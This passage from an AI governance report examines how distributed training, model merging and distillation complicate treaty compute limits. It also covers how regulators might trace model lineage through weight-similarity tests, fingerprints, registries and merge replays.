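| Parameters | Two workers | Four workers | Eight workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 550 million | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 2.4 billion | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 10 billion | 1.04 | 0.94 | not tested |

The conversion turns tiny differences in loss into large differences in compute, so the second decimal place means little. It is clearer that distributed training wastes less compute as models grow and more compute as developers add workers.

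Charles and colleagues also varied H between 1 and 300. The loss rose gradually with H, and less in larger models, except that H = 1 did worst because DiLoCo's outer optimizer suits less frequent updates. They conclude that developers can combine the weights of large models quite infrequently. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) found a similarly gradual rise with eight workers, from a loss of 2.950 at H = 30 to 2.957 at 60, 2.976 at 120 and 3.008 at 240. The paper also replaced DiLoCo's averaging during training with a version of Iso-C, one of the merging methods that Hitit and colleagues tested on finished models, and this reduced the loss at every interval.

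The method matters at least as much as the interval. *Accelerating Gossip SGD with Periodic Global Averaging* (2021) trained BERT-Large, a language model with 330 million parameters, using plain local SGD with H = 6. The model finished with a loss of 2.85, compared with 1.75 for step-by-step training. DiLoCo did far better two years later with an interval more than eighty times as long.

Rahman lists Covenant-72B as the largest published run based on DiLoCo. It has 72.7 billion parameters and took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, about half the limit in the MIRI draft and forty times the compute used for the 10-billion-parameter models of Charles and colleagues. It matched the quality of Meta's Llama-2-70B with substantially fewer training tokens, which shows that the method works at this size. But because Llama-2-70B dates from 2023, the comparison doesn't measure how much compute the participants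 lost by working apart.

### A single average at the end

None of these interval experiments covers the last row of the table, where the workers combine only once. *Parallel SGD* (2016) explains why that case could be different. Without averaging during training, workers may settle on different solutions whose average is bad, while regular averaging tends to pull them towards the same solution.

Workers that start from a well-trained model are often already close enough to merge. In *lo-fi*, Wortsman, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned image classifiers on four groups of chips that exchanged nothing until a final average. The larger classifier reached 87.10 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, compared with 87.12 per cent when the groups exchanged corrections at every step. The smaller one scored 86.00 per cent with only the final average and 85.96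 per cent with exchanges at every step. The two methods also performed equally well on language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. But merging added little in this test, since one copy of the smaller classifier already scored 85.66 per cent on its own.

When copies of a model start untrained, a little contact during training makes a great difference to how well they merge. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of a Single Global Merging in Decentralized Learning*, trained copies of an image classifier on very different mixtures of pictures. In each of 300 rounds, a copy had a one-in-five chance of exchanging weights with another, so it made about 60 exchanges in all. Individually, the copies did poorly on the full range of pictures, hardly better than copies trained with no contact. But averaging them all once at the end brought accuracy close to that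 of federated learning, in which a central server regularly averages everyone's weights. Averaging the copies trained with no contact produced a useless model.

The nearest thing to a natural break is therefore between workers that have no contact during training and workers that have some, and it appears only when the workers did not start from a shared trained model or drifted far apart. Averaging Li and colleagues' experts failed without a seed phase but worked after one. Morrison and colleagues' specialists started from the same finished model, but their average still collapsed after heavy training. The break disappears if the developer combines the experts in an ensemble instead of averaging them. Li and colleagues' largest ensemble beat a single dense model without any seed phase or contact.

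For policy estimates, Rahman models the efficiency left at longer intervals as 1 − α × log10(H), with α about 0.05 for a model of 250 billion parameters. This gives 0.91 at H = 50 and 0.87 at H = 500. The formula would still give 0.75 for a single average after 100,000 steps, which the failed averages of untrained copies contradict. It must stop holding at some value of H, but that value depends on the starting model, the data and the outer optimizer, so a treaty cannot use the formula to set one limit on H that would hold for all developers.

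### Legal tests for a single run

A treaty could still set a maximum interval by convention, for example by counting workers as one run if they combine their weights at least every 1,000 steps. This test would count hardly anyone unfairly. It would group together phone owners whose devices train a shared model while keeping their data private, but they are training one model. The test would miss every project that combines weights less often, including all forms of Branch-Train-Merge.

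Steps are also an unreliable unit. With a fixed dataset, a developer who doubles the amount of text per step halves the number of steps, and Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo copes well with large batches of text. The treaty would therefore have to express the interval between combinations in FLOP or as a share of the run. Even then, honest developers have reasons to vary it. *AutoLoCo* (2026) adjusts the interval during training, and *Not Every Sync Is Safe* (2026) schedules combinations around other work on shared machines. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), the workers do not wait for one another, so they do not all combine at the same moment.

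Counting combinations avoids the problem of irregular timing. With a minimum of ten, the third row of the table would be one run. But hobbyists who fine-tune and merge one another's models through ten generations would also count as one run, although they never worked together. Cohere's *Command A*, which went through two rounds of merging, would not count as one run, nor would a project with one final average. Zhu and colleagues found that contact late in training helps more than early contact, so the number of combinations is a poor measure of their effect. Lowering the minimum to one would cover every merge, and the test would become a summed-parent rule.

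A test based on a common starting model is easier to describe, but it is far too broad. It would cover almost all community merges, as well as the models of two companies that fine-tune the same open model without knowing of each other. It would also miss assemblies of unrelated models, and workers like those of Zhu and colleagues, which had no trained model in common. Douillard and colleagues started DiLoCo from random weights with almost no loss of quality, so drafters would have to say whether identical random weights count as a common model.

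Under a common-plan test, training runs count as one if the people involved intended from the outset to combine the results. Evidence might include an agreement between the developers or a scheme that assigns each worker a share of the data. Wortsman and colleagues describe their lo-fi method as splitting one large fine-tuning job into several smaller ones, so it would count as one run even though the models are averaged only once. The test would also cover organisations that contribute experts to a shared model, as FlexOlmo allows, because this legitimate collaboration still produces one model from pooled compute. It should not cover a developer who tries ten settings to find the best and only later decides to average the results. It misses models from unconnected developers that someone merges after release. It also depends on evidence that may not exist, since in one version of the lo-fi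 experiments each group of processors ran as an independent job.

Common control is the simplest test to apply, because company records show who owns what. It should apply only to runs whose weights end up in the same model, because otherwise it would add together the compute of a company's unrelated models. It would still miss Covenant-72B, the clearest large example of a single distributed run, because its participants were independent.

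The table shows which projects each test would treat as one run.

| Project | Interval of at most 1,000 steps | At least ten combinations | Common starting model | Common plan | Common control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's DiLoCo run, H = 500 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The same run by independent volunteers | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| One company's ten long runs from one seed, averaged once | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
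| Experts that several organisations train for a shared model | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Two strangers' fine-tuned copies, merged by a third person | no | no | yes | no | no |

The common-plan test gives the most sensible answers because it covers the first four projects and leaves out the strangers. A common plan can be hard to prove, but a technical test could help. A treaty could presume that workers who exchange weights during training share a plan, and let them show otherwise. If they exchange nothing until training ends, a regulator would have to prove the plan from documents or testimony.

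### Adding up workloads and registering clusters

In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) propose a way to find connected runs. They borrow the term "structuring" from finance, where it means breaking up a large transaction to keep each part below a reporting limit. In AI, a developer would do this by dividing a large training job into consecutive jobs, each continuing from the last one's weights, or into parallel jobs that exchange updates.

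Seferis and Fist propose that cloud companies verify their customers' identities and report any job that might be training, starting well below the legal limit. For a limit of 10^26 operations, they suggest looking at jobs from 10^24. A regulator would add up each customer's consecutive jobs, as well as parallel jobs that exchange more than a set amount of data, and inspect the customer if a total exceeded the limit. This would flag an honest laboratory that trains several unrelated models in a row, but Seferis and Fist accept that because the only consequence is an inspection.

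Seferis and Fist conceded that the method fails if the parts can be trained almost independently and then combined, citing Branch-Train-MiX as an example. They doubted that such methods would work for the largest models, and noted that low-communication training had been shown only for models with up to about a billion parameters. Covenant-72B is more than seventy times that size, though its participants did combine their work during training. Nobody has published an equally large model assembled from independently trained experts. Seferis and Fist also expected exchanges at regular intervals to form a recognisable pattern, but newer methods with irregular timing make this less certain.

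Rahman recommends monitoring hardware more closely. Countries would have to register any cluster of AI chips that exceeds a set processing speed or amount of memory. Earlier proposals used speed alone, which leaves out clusters that are fairly slow but can hold a large model. Rahman would add a chip registry, whistleblower protections and short-notice inspections. Rahman concludes that without such measures, distributed training could exceed every compute limit that governments have adopted or experts have proposed. That conclusion depends on a simulator whose main efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 workers, so its results for much larger networks are uncertain.

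MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) had already added the memory limit to the draft treaty's definition of a cluster. That definition also covers chips that are "networked to perform workloads together", however slow their connections. This is close to a common-plan test for hardware, and it plainly covers workers that combine every 500 steps. It fits less well when ten clusters exchange nothing until their models are finished. Registration still helps, because inspectors can see what each registered cluster trains even if it has no contact with the others. To add the ten runs' compute together, the treaty would also need a clause on training runs carried out under a common plan to produce one model.

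## What weights and registries can prove about a model's parents

A regulator who counts parent compute, or adds together runs that belong to a common plan, has to know which models a merged model came from. Developers can declare this in a registry. Inspectors can also compare weights, because training leaves much of a network's starting arrangement in place. These comparisons are good at detecting that two models are related but weaker at showing how, and they do not show how much compute an ancestor took.

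### Testing whether two models are related

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, test whether two models started from independent random weights. Their simplest test relies on permutation symmetry, the fact that reordering a network's hidden units leaves its behaviour unchanged. An inspector measures how similar model A's weights are to model B's, position by position. The inspector then shuffles A's hidden units at random to make 99 copies and compares each copy with B. If the models are unrelated, A's real order has no special connection to B, so it has only a one-in-a-hundred chance of being more similar than every copy. The result is a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would look at least this similar by luck:

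p = (1 + number of copies at least as similar to B as A is) ÷ (1 + number of copies)

With 99 copies, p cannot fall below 0.01. To get stronger evidence without making millions of copies, the researchers also paired each hidden unit in A with its closest match in B. In related models, most units pair with the unit that has the same number, while in unrelated models the pairing is random.

The tests covered 21 public models with the architecture of Meta's Llama 7B, which form 210 pairs. The pairing tests gave extremely small p-values for all 69 related pairs. One of the related models, Llemma, was made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, equal to 37.5 per cent of the tokens used to train Llama 2 itself.

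An inspector can choose the false-alarm rate of these tests in advance, which matters when comparing a new model with a whole registry. If the registry holds 10,000 unrelated models, a p-value cut-off of 0.01 produces about 100 false alarms on average. A cut-off of one in a million reduces that average to about 0.01, and the p-values for related models are still far below it.

The exact tests require both models to have the same architecture and assume that nobody has tried to disguise the connection, so Zhu and colleagues designed a more robust test. In most current language models, each feedforward block calculates two values for every hidden unit and multiplies them. The researchers run text through both models, match the units by the first value, and match them again by the second. The two matchings agree if the models are related.

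This test also found every related pair among the 21 models, and the scores of the 141 unrelated pairs were spread as p-values should be. But 141 pairs are too few to establish a false-alarm rate of one in a million. The researchers also trained two nearly identical models on the same dataset from different random starts. After 18 billion tokens, the pair's score was 0.027, which would be a false alarm at the common cut-off of 0.05. Inspectors should therefore use a much stricter cut-off.

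The robust test can compare individual layers, which would help with assembled models. It identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta probably used to initialize the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. It still detected the connection when the researchers retrained single feedforward blocks from scratch. An inspector might use a similar comparison to trace the blocks of a mixture-of-experts model back to separate experts.

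Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compare two models without running either, starting with the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token. They calculate the rotation that best aligns one model's table with the other's. Related models need hardly any rotation, because little in training would change the orientation they started with. On a benchmark called LeaFBench, the method detected every related pair at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, while four other methods detected between 37 and 99 per cent. Zhang and Goldstein accept that some deliberate changes might escape their method.

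These tests also come out positive for two models that began from the same random weights, even if they shared no training. A positive result therefore does not by itself justify the lower total that comes from counting a shared ancestor's training compute only once. A developer who claims that lower total should have to produce the ancestor and the record of its training run.

### Family trees and merged models

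The independence tests cannot distinguish a parent and child from two siblings. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, tried to reconstruct whole family trees from weights. They first grouped models whose weights were close. Within each group, they linked the closest models and estimated which model in each linked pair came first.

Kurtosis, a measure of how many of a model's weights have extreme values, can indicate which of two related models is the parent. It rises during broad pre-training and falls during specialised fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned child normally has a lower value than its parent. An inspector has to know which kind of training took place, because after broad training the child normally has the higher value.

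The researchers tested four collections, each with 105 image models in five family trees. They recovered between 83 and 100 per cent of the links, counting a link as correct only if its direction was right. In a deeper tree of 121 models, accuracy was 79 per cent. The method also recovered all but one of the links among five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. These results are from 2024, and nearly all concern image models, which are much smaller than the language models a treaty would cover.

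A merged model doesn't fit into such a tree, because it has several parents. Horwitz and colleagues made a small test of this case. They averaged three unrelated image models in pairs, fine-tuned five versions of each average, and correctly identified both parents every time. But the similarities did not show how much each parent had contributed:

| Equal average of | Similarity to ImageNet model | Similarity to DINO model | Similarity to MAE model |
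|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and DINO models | 0.976 | 0.192 | −0.001 |
| ImageNet and MAE models | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.524 |
| DINO and MAE models | −0.001 | 0.303 | 0.940 |

Here 1 means two sets of weights point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common. Each parent supplied half of the average, but the ImageNet model looks about five times as important as the DINO model, probably because its weights are about five times as large overall.

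Merges of language models would also be harder to trace because useful averages nearly always combine models descended from a common ancestor, and every model descended from it resembles the merged one. An inspector would have to subtract the ancestor's weights and compare the much smaller changes that remain.

### Tests that need only a model's answers

Inspectors may have no access to the weights of a model that a company offers only as an online service. Comparing its answers with another model's is an unreliable way to tell whether the two are related. CodeLlama is a descendant of Llama 2, but Zhu and colleagues found that its outputs differed more from Llama 2's than the outputs of two unrelated models did. Zhang and Goldstein point out that models of different origin can also give nearly identical answers to open-ended questions.

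Rare knowledge is better evidence. Zhang and Goldstein describe a case in which people tested a model called Llama3-V on rare oracle bone inscriptions, an ancient form of Chinese writing, and its answers helped link it to another model, MiniCPM. But such a test depends on finding the right questions, and the original developer may be the only one who knows some of them.

A developer can also plant a fingerprint in a model before releasing it. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) encodes the owner's identity in a pattern spread over many answers, with enough redundancy to correct some errors. Nearly all of the pattern survived fine-tuning on three instruction datasets in three model families. It also remained stable after moderate pruning, which removes some of a model's parameters.

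Fingerprints can survive merging too. In *SRAF* (2025), researchers optimised a fingerprint on the mathematics model WizardMath-7B, and it transferred well to merges of that model with Llama-2-7B made with eight different methods. A merge of ten models would be a harder test, because a plain average keeps only a tenth of any change present in a single parent, presumably including a planted mark.

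*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes tests that look for traces of one model's training data in another model or its text. The tests have exact false-alarm rates and don't require planting anything. The tester needs the first model's training data, which many developers are reluctant to disclose. The tester must also either collect a large amount of text from the suspect model or retrain several models for comparison. A treaty body could require developers to keep their data for such tests, but it would probably use the tests only in serious disputes.

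| Method | What the tester needs | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exact independence test | weights of both models, same architecture | assumes no disguise |
| Robust independence test | weights of both models, and text to run through them | false-alarm rate checked on only 141 pairs |
| Embedding comparison | part of both models' weights | cannot separate shared training from a shared random start |
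| Family-tree recovery | weights of the whole collection | one parent per model, mostly tested on images |
| Planted fingerprint | answers, and a mark placed beforehand | useless for unmarked models |
| Training-data test | answers or text, and the original training data | costly |

### The dispute over Pangu Pro MoE

A public dispute in 2025 showed how hard it can be to settle a model's origin from statistics alone. Writing as the Honest AGI Community, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) claimed in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* that Huawei had made its Pangu Pro MoE model by upcycling Qwen2.5-14B, a dense model from Alibaba. Huawei's technical report had presented the model as the company's own work and described training on 13 trillion tokens.

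The accusers calculated the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out values are, for each of four attention weight matrices in every layer. Plotting these figures from the first layer to the last gives four curves per model. They rescaled the curves and calculated the correlation between those of two models, where 1 is perfect correlation. They preferred attention matrices because upcycling directly changes the feedforward blocks.

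The attention curves of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had correlations of 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Pangu and Qwen also had similar curves for their feedforward blocks. As a check, Yoon and colleagues examined Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba had openly upcycled from a dense model with 1.8 billion parameters. Its attention curves had stayed close to the dense model's.

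Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation in July 2025. It said it had not built Pangu by continuing to train another company's model and had followed the licences of the open-source code it used.

The method gave grounds for suspicion, not proof. Each curve has only a few dozen points, one per layer, and neighbouring layers often have similar values. Two curves can therefore correlate strongly by chance, or because developers made similar design choices. Twelve models form only 66 pairs, too few to show how often unrelated models reach a correlation of 0.93. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so the score did not neatly separate close relatives from distant ones. Pangu also used a different tokenizer, and the accusers could only guess how Huawei might have replaced Qwen's embeddings.

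The method did better in a later test, the LeaFBench comparison by Zhang and Goldstein, where it detected 99.2 per cent of related pairs at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. This makes the accusation harder to dismiss, but a good average on a benchmark does not prove one disputed case. Curves of standard deviations also cannot show whether Huawei copied weights, and the accusers' statements about the motives of Huawei's staff went well beyond their data. Early checkpoints and training logs would be much better evidence, because they would show what weights the run started from.

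Under a treaty, such a dispute could change a model's compute count by more than the entire limit in the MIRI draft. Alibaba has said that it trained Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP for a 14-billion-parameter model. A lineage count would add that compute to Huawei's own training if the accusers were right, but not if Huawei was.

### Shared ancestry as evidence of a common plan

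Even a conclusive test would show only that two models share an ancestor. Developers who have never heard of each other start from the same popular open models, so a shared ancestor is weak evidence that anyone coordinated the models' training.

A shared ancestor is weak evidence that developers planned to merge two models. In an invented example, inspectors examine 1,000 pairs of models from different developers, and the developers of 10 pairs planned to merge them. All 10 planned pairs share an ancestor, but so do 400 of the other 990. Finding a shared ancestor therefore raises the probability of a plan from 1 per cent to 2.4 per cent (10 of 410). A perfect ancestry test would not improve that figure, because the 400 unplanned pairs really are related.

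More specific evidence can make a large difference. The last two rows of the table show the results if half of the planned pairs use an unpublished ancestor and very few of the others do.

| What inspectors find | Planned pairs | Unplanned pairs | Probability of a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Shared ancestor | 10 | 400 | 2.4% |
| Shared public ancestor, and data that divide one collection without overlap | 4 | 4 | 50% |
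| Shared unpublished ancestor | 5 | 1 | 83% |

Inspectors could suspect an unpublished ancestor if two models are related to each other but to no model in the registry. They could be wrong, because one developer may have obtained the other's model without any plan to merge, or both may have used leaked weights. Zhu and colleagues confirmed one such case by showing that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, is related to Llama 2-70B.

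A medical company and a law firm would choose different texts anyway, so a difference in subject is not enough to show that developers divided up the data. Two training sets that split the same unusual collection, with no document in both, would be stronger evidence, but inspectors would need the data records to find it. Matching training schedules, or a merge recipe written before the runs began, would also strengthen the case. A treaty could use shared ancestry to decide where to investigate, and require some of this other evidence before treating several runs as one.

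### What developers declare now

Hugging Face lets developers name a base model in the metadata of a model's page and say whether the new model is a fine-tuned version, an adapter, a compressed version or a merge. Developers of merged models can list several parents. Mergekit normally saves the merge recipe with the merged model, so many merges could come with a usable record at no extra effort.

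In practice the records have been poor. Horwitz and colleagues analysed more than 800,000 models on the site, using Llama 3 to read their descriptions. About 60 per cent of the models had no useful information on which earlier model the developer had started from. About 290,000 had no description, and about 35 per cent of the rest had descriptions that lacked this information.

Descriptions that mentioned an earlier model often gave only the original base and left out the generations in between. After reading 500 descriptions by hand, the researchers estimated that fewer than 165,000 models, about a fifth of the total, had descriptions that named their actual parent. If the parent had the same one-in-five chance of being named at each generation, fewer than one in a hundred models would have a complete record going back three generations. Documentation may have improved since this 2024 count,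 but a regulator could not have calculated a lineage total for most of these models.

### What a treaty registry would record

Existing proposals pay more attention to registering chips than models. In the comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten, seven of the eight proposals include a registry of chip locations, but none of the listed policies is a registry of model lineages. A treaty body could create one with an entry for every model that comes out of a reportable training run or merge. The table applies this to the earlier example of ten models trained from one seed:

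| Model | Parents | Compute of this step | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | none | 8 × 10^23 FLOP | pre-training |
| Copies 1 to 10 | seed | 10^23 FLOP each | further training |
| Merged model | copies 1 to 10 | about 3 × 10^11 operations | equal average |

An official finds the once-only count by starting at the merged model, tracing its parents back to the beginning and adding the compute of each step once. The total is 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Without the parents column, the official might count the seed's compute ten times.

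Each entry should also contain a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code calculated from the file. Identical files have the same hash, and changing even one number produces a completely different hash. The registry could therefore identify a parent exactly without storing its weights. But hashes can't show that two slightly different files are closely related. For example, rounding a model's weights to save memory changes its hash. Inspectors would use hashes to check declared parents and independence tests to look for undeclared ones.

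The registry should record each hash when the training run ends, before anyone proposes a merge. Otherwise a developer could invent a parent afterwards to fit the merged model. The compute figure should come from the monitored facility rather than from the developer alone. Inspectors under the MIRI draft would already see the runs in this example, so the registry would mainly add the parent links and the merges.

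### Repeating a merge

An inspector who has the parent models and the merging recipe can recreate the merged model. Koopmanschap and Barten find that three of their eight proposals, including the MIRI draft, have inspectors rerun workloads that a developer has declared. Recreating a merge is a form of this check that needs much less compute. Repeating even part of a large training run takes many chips, but a single computer could average ten 30-billion-parameter models in a few minutes.

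The recipe has to be precise. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding ten numbers in a different order can change the last digit, which changes the hash. The registry should therefore record the software version, the number format and the order of the parents. DARE discards changes at random, so its recipe must also include the random seed. If the hashes still differ, the inspector can compare the two models parameter by parameter and allow for rounding.

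When a developer trains a model further after merging, the inspector can repeat only the merge. The registry would need a hash of the merged weights from before that training and a separate entry for the training itself. The same applies to an assembled mixture-of-experts model, where an inspector can repeat the copying of expert blocks and the averaging of shared layers with little compute, but not the joint training that usually follows.

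Developers may not want to hand over unreleased parent models, so inspectors could run the check on a computer at the developer's site and take away only the hashes and the result. A match would show that the declared parents and recipe produce the declared model, but confidence in the parents' compute figures would still depend on how well inspectors monitored the original training runs.

If the recipe is missing, an inspector can sometimes recover it. For a plain average of relatives, the merged model's difference from its base is a weighted sum of the parents' differences:

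W − W_0 = a_1 × Δ_1 + a_2 × Δ_2 + … + a_k × Δ_k

Comparing a 30-billion-parameter model with ten candidate parents gives 30 billion equations for ten unknowns, which are the proportions of each parent in the merge. If no combination fits, the model has an undeclared parent, or the developer edited or trained it after the merge. This works only for merging methods that linearly combine the parents' differences from their base model, and later training makes the estimated proportions less exact.

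### Parents that a registry would miss

A failed replay shows that something is missing but doesn't identify it. To identify an undeclared parent, the inspector needs its weights or some distinctive mark in its answers. If the developer kept the parent secret and trained it outside monitored facilities, the registry has no record of the model or its compute. A registry built on approved runs would also omit parents trained below a reporting threshold. The treaty could require anyone merging such models to register them when they do so, but inspectors would have no earlier record to check the declaration against.

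A distilled student model inherits no weights from its teacher. Zhu and colleagues treat a student as independent of its teacher if it started from its own random weights, which is correct for their purpose but doesn't help trace the teacher's compute. A registry could ask developers to declare teachers as well as parents. Inspectors would have to check the declaration against records of where the training data came from, because repeating the student's training would take as much compute as the original run.

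Models from countries outside the treaty may come with no reliable record. If the weights are public, the treaty body can store them in the registry and estimate the compute from the parameters and reported training tokens, or assign a default figure. It could do the same for models released before the treaty, since the 50 to 100 that Scher and colleagues count above 10^24 FLOP are few enough to enter by hand. Inspectors could then recognise undeclared descendants of all these models. They could not recognise descendants of a model that a non-party had trained in secret and never released, unless a member state obtained a copy.

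## Whether narrow specialists add up to a broad hazardous capability

Regulators could be wrong to approve a merged model even if a complete record of its parents shows that each was small, specialised and harmless. A harmful project may need several skills, and if each parent has only one of them, every parent will pass a safety test even though the merged model has them all.

### Coverage and composition

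A merged model has coverage if it can do both task A and task B, and composition if it can solve problems that need both skills at once. For example, a merge of a Japanese model and a mathematics model shows coverage if it can chat in Japanese and solve equations in English. It shows composition if it can solve mathematics problems written in Japanese, as Sakana's merged model did. Most merging benchmarks measure only coverage, because researchers test skills such as mathematics and programming separately and average the scores.

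Coverage alone can be enough for a project with separate steps. In an invented example, a project has two independent steps, and each of two specialists succeeds at its own step 90 per cent of the time and at the other 10 per cent. Either specialist alone completes the project 9 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.1). A merged model that manages each step 80 per cent of the time completes it 64 per cent of the time. But a person who uses each specialist for its own step succeeds 81 per cent of the time without merging them. Merging therefore adds most danger when a single step needs both skills, or when the user doesn't know how to divide up the work.

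### Experiments with harmless skills

Prabhakar, Li and colleagues (2024) tested composition directly in *LoRA Soups*. They trained two adapters for Meta's Llama-7B, one on mathematics and one on programming. For the test they used GSM-Hard, which has 1,319 school-style word problems with awkwardly large numbers. The model had to reason through each problem and write a short program, which a computer ran to get the answer.

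The researchers combined the adapters by adding the adapters' changes to the base model, in proportions learned separately for each layer using about 5 per cent of the training data. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| | Without the programming adapter | With the programming adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Without the mathematics adapter | 5.91 | 8.04 |
| With the mathematics adapter | 14.18 | 21.11 |

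The programming adapter alone added 2.1 percentage points and the mathematics adapter 8.3, but the two together added 15.2. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that the merged model solved problems that neither parent could. They reason that the parents between them solved at most 16.3 per cent of the problems, which leaves at least 4.8 per cent, or about 63 problems, that only the merged model solved.

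The argument assumes that both adapters still solved every problem the base model solved. Without that assumption, the two adapters might have solved entirely different problems, together covering 22.2 per cent of the total, more than the merged model solved. The result is good evidence of composition, but only a problem-by-problem comparison could prove it.

A single adapter trained on both datasets solved 18.8 per cent. It sometimes failed to write a program when asked, which may explain part of the difference. TIES and DARE did worse than this joint training, so how well the skills combined depended on the merging method. Merging with learned proportions also beat joint training on questions about a game manual and on reading biomedical texts, although models that could look things up in the game manual did better than either.

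The researchers also report failures. They trained adapters on different layouts of one task, counting the words that contain a given letter, and tested the merged adapters on new layouts. Of three pairs, one worked well, one gave mixed results and one failed with every merging method. When they merged three adapters, every method did worse than joint training. They conclude that joint training is still the best choice when a task needs many skills. Layouts of a letter-counting task differ far less than separate skills do, so these results are only weak evidence that merging many specialists would fail to produce a broad hazardous capability.

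None of these experiments used hazardous skills, and none of the merging studies discussed so far reports a hazardous capability that arose only from merging harmless specialists. The studies weren't designed to find one, so their results don't show that such merges are safe. A proper test would compare the base model, each specialist, the merged model, and the specialists used in turn by one person, on tasks that need several skills. If the merged model did no better than the specialists used in turn, merging would add convenience but no new ability.

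### How laboratories combine specialists by distillation

Large developers now often combine specialists by distillation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training specialists from one base checkpoint in mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agentic tasks (using tools over many steps), agentic coding and agentic search. Each specialist went through large-scale reinforcement learning and then produced training data for the final model. DeepSeek reports that models trained on this data performed "only marginally below" the specialists, and that further reinforcement learning closed the gap.

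The Chinese company Xiaomi uses multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which the student practises on its own answers. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) explains the method. The student answers a question, and the teacher for that subject calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token. The training signal for a token is:

signal = log(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability)

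If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the signal is log(0.6/0.3), or about 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.1 and the student gives it 0.4, the signal is log(0.1/0.4), or about −1.39, and training makes it less likely. Xiaomi normally adds a reward for good final answers, so the student can improve on its teachers.

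The table compares the student with its best specialist on the seven tests for which Xiaomi used one.

| Test | Student before | Best specialist | Student after | Difference from specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 | +0.2 |
| HMMT February 2025 (competition mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 | +1.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 | +0.6 |
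| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | −0.8 |
| Tau2-Bench (using tools for customers) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 | +0.7 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecoms | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 | +0.3 |
| BrowseComp (searching the web) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 | −6.3 |

The student matched or beat the specialist on five tests and came close on a sixth. On web search, however, it closed only about a third of the gap, so Xiaomi's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every field is too strong. On five other tests, the best teacher was the student's own earlier version, and the student's scores ranged from 4.1 points above that version's to 3.9 points below.

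DeepSeek has since adopted on-policy distillation too. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes distilling more than ten teachers into one student, and says this largely avoids the performance losses common when developers merge weights or train on all subjects at once. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 as further examples of combining specialists, and *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes using the method with four teachers.

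In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi first trains one model on many subjects with reinforcement learning, then uses distillation to add fields where answers are hard to check automatically, such as scientific research. On DeepSWE, a programming test, the larger model scored 72.6 after reinforcement learning and 71.9 in its final form, while the smaller one rose from 65.7 to 67.9. If Xiaomi measured both stages the same way, adding the new fields did little harm to programming performance. The final scores reflect both kinds of training, so they don't show how much distillation contributed.

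### Distilled parents and the compute count

Distillation can also follow merging. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, made five specialists from one 30-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. They merged the specialists with equal weights, then distilled all five into the merged model for 50 training updates. They also tried the same distillation with other models as the starting point. The second column counts the specialists whose weights went into each model.

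| Model | Specialists in its weights | Science and maths | Questions about images | Documents | Using software | Physical surroundings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 71.8 | 51.3 | 51.0 | 58.1 |
| Best specialist in each field | does not apply | 72.9 | 66.4 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 56.0 | 70.9 |
| Document specialist | 1 | 71.5 | 61.3 | 79.6 | 76.1 | 53.3 | 68.4 |
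| Equal merge | 5 | 67.5 | 62.3 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 54.3 | 67.6 |
| Base model, distilled | 0 | 67.1 | 61.5 | 74.9 | 76.3 | 52.7 | 66.5 |
| Document specialist, distilled | 1 | 69.9 | 65.3 | 78.8 | 78.2 | 56.0 | 69.7 |
| Equal merge, distilled | 5 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 77.8 | 78.3 | 57.1 | 69.8 |

The merge closed 74 per cent of the gap in coverage between the base model and the best specialists, and distillation closed two thirds of what remained. But before distillation, the merge had lower average coverage than the document specialist, which had already trained on several fields. Results also vary between studies. Chang and colleagues cite one in which an equal merge of text specialists closed less than half the gap, and another in which merging recovered most of the gains from distillation.

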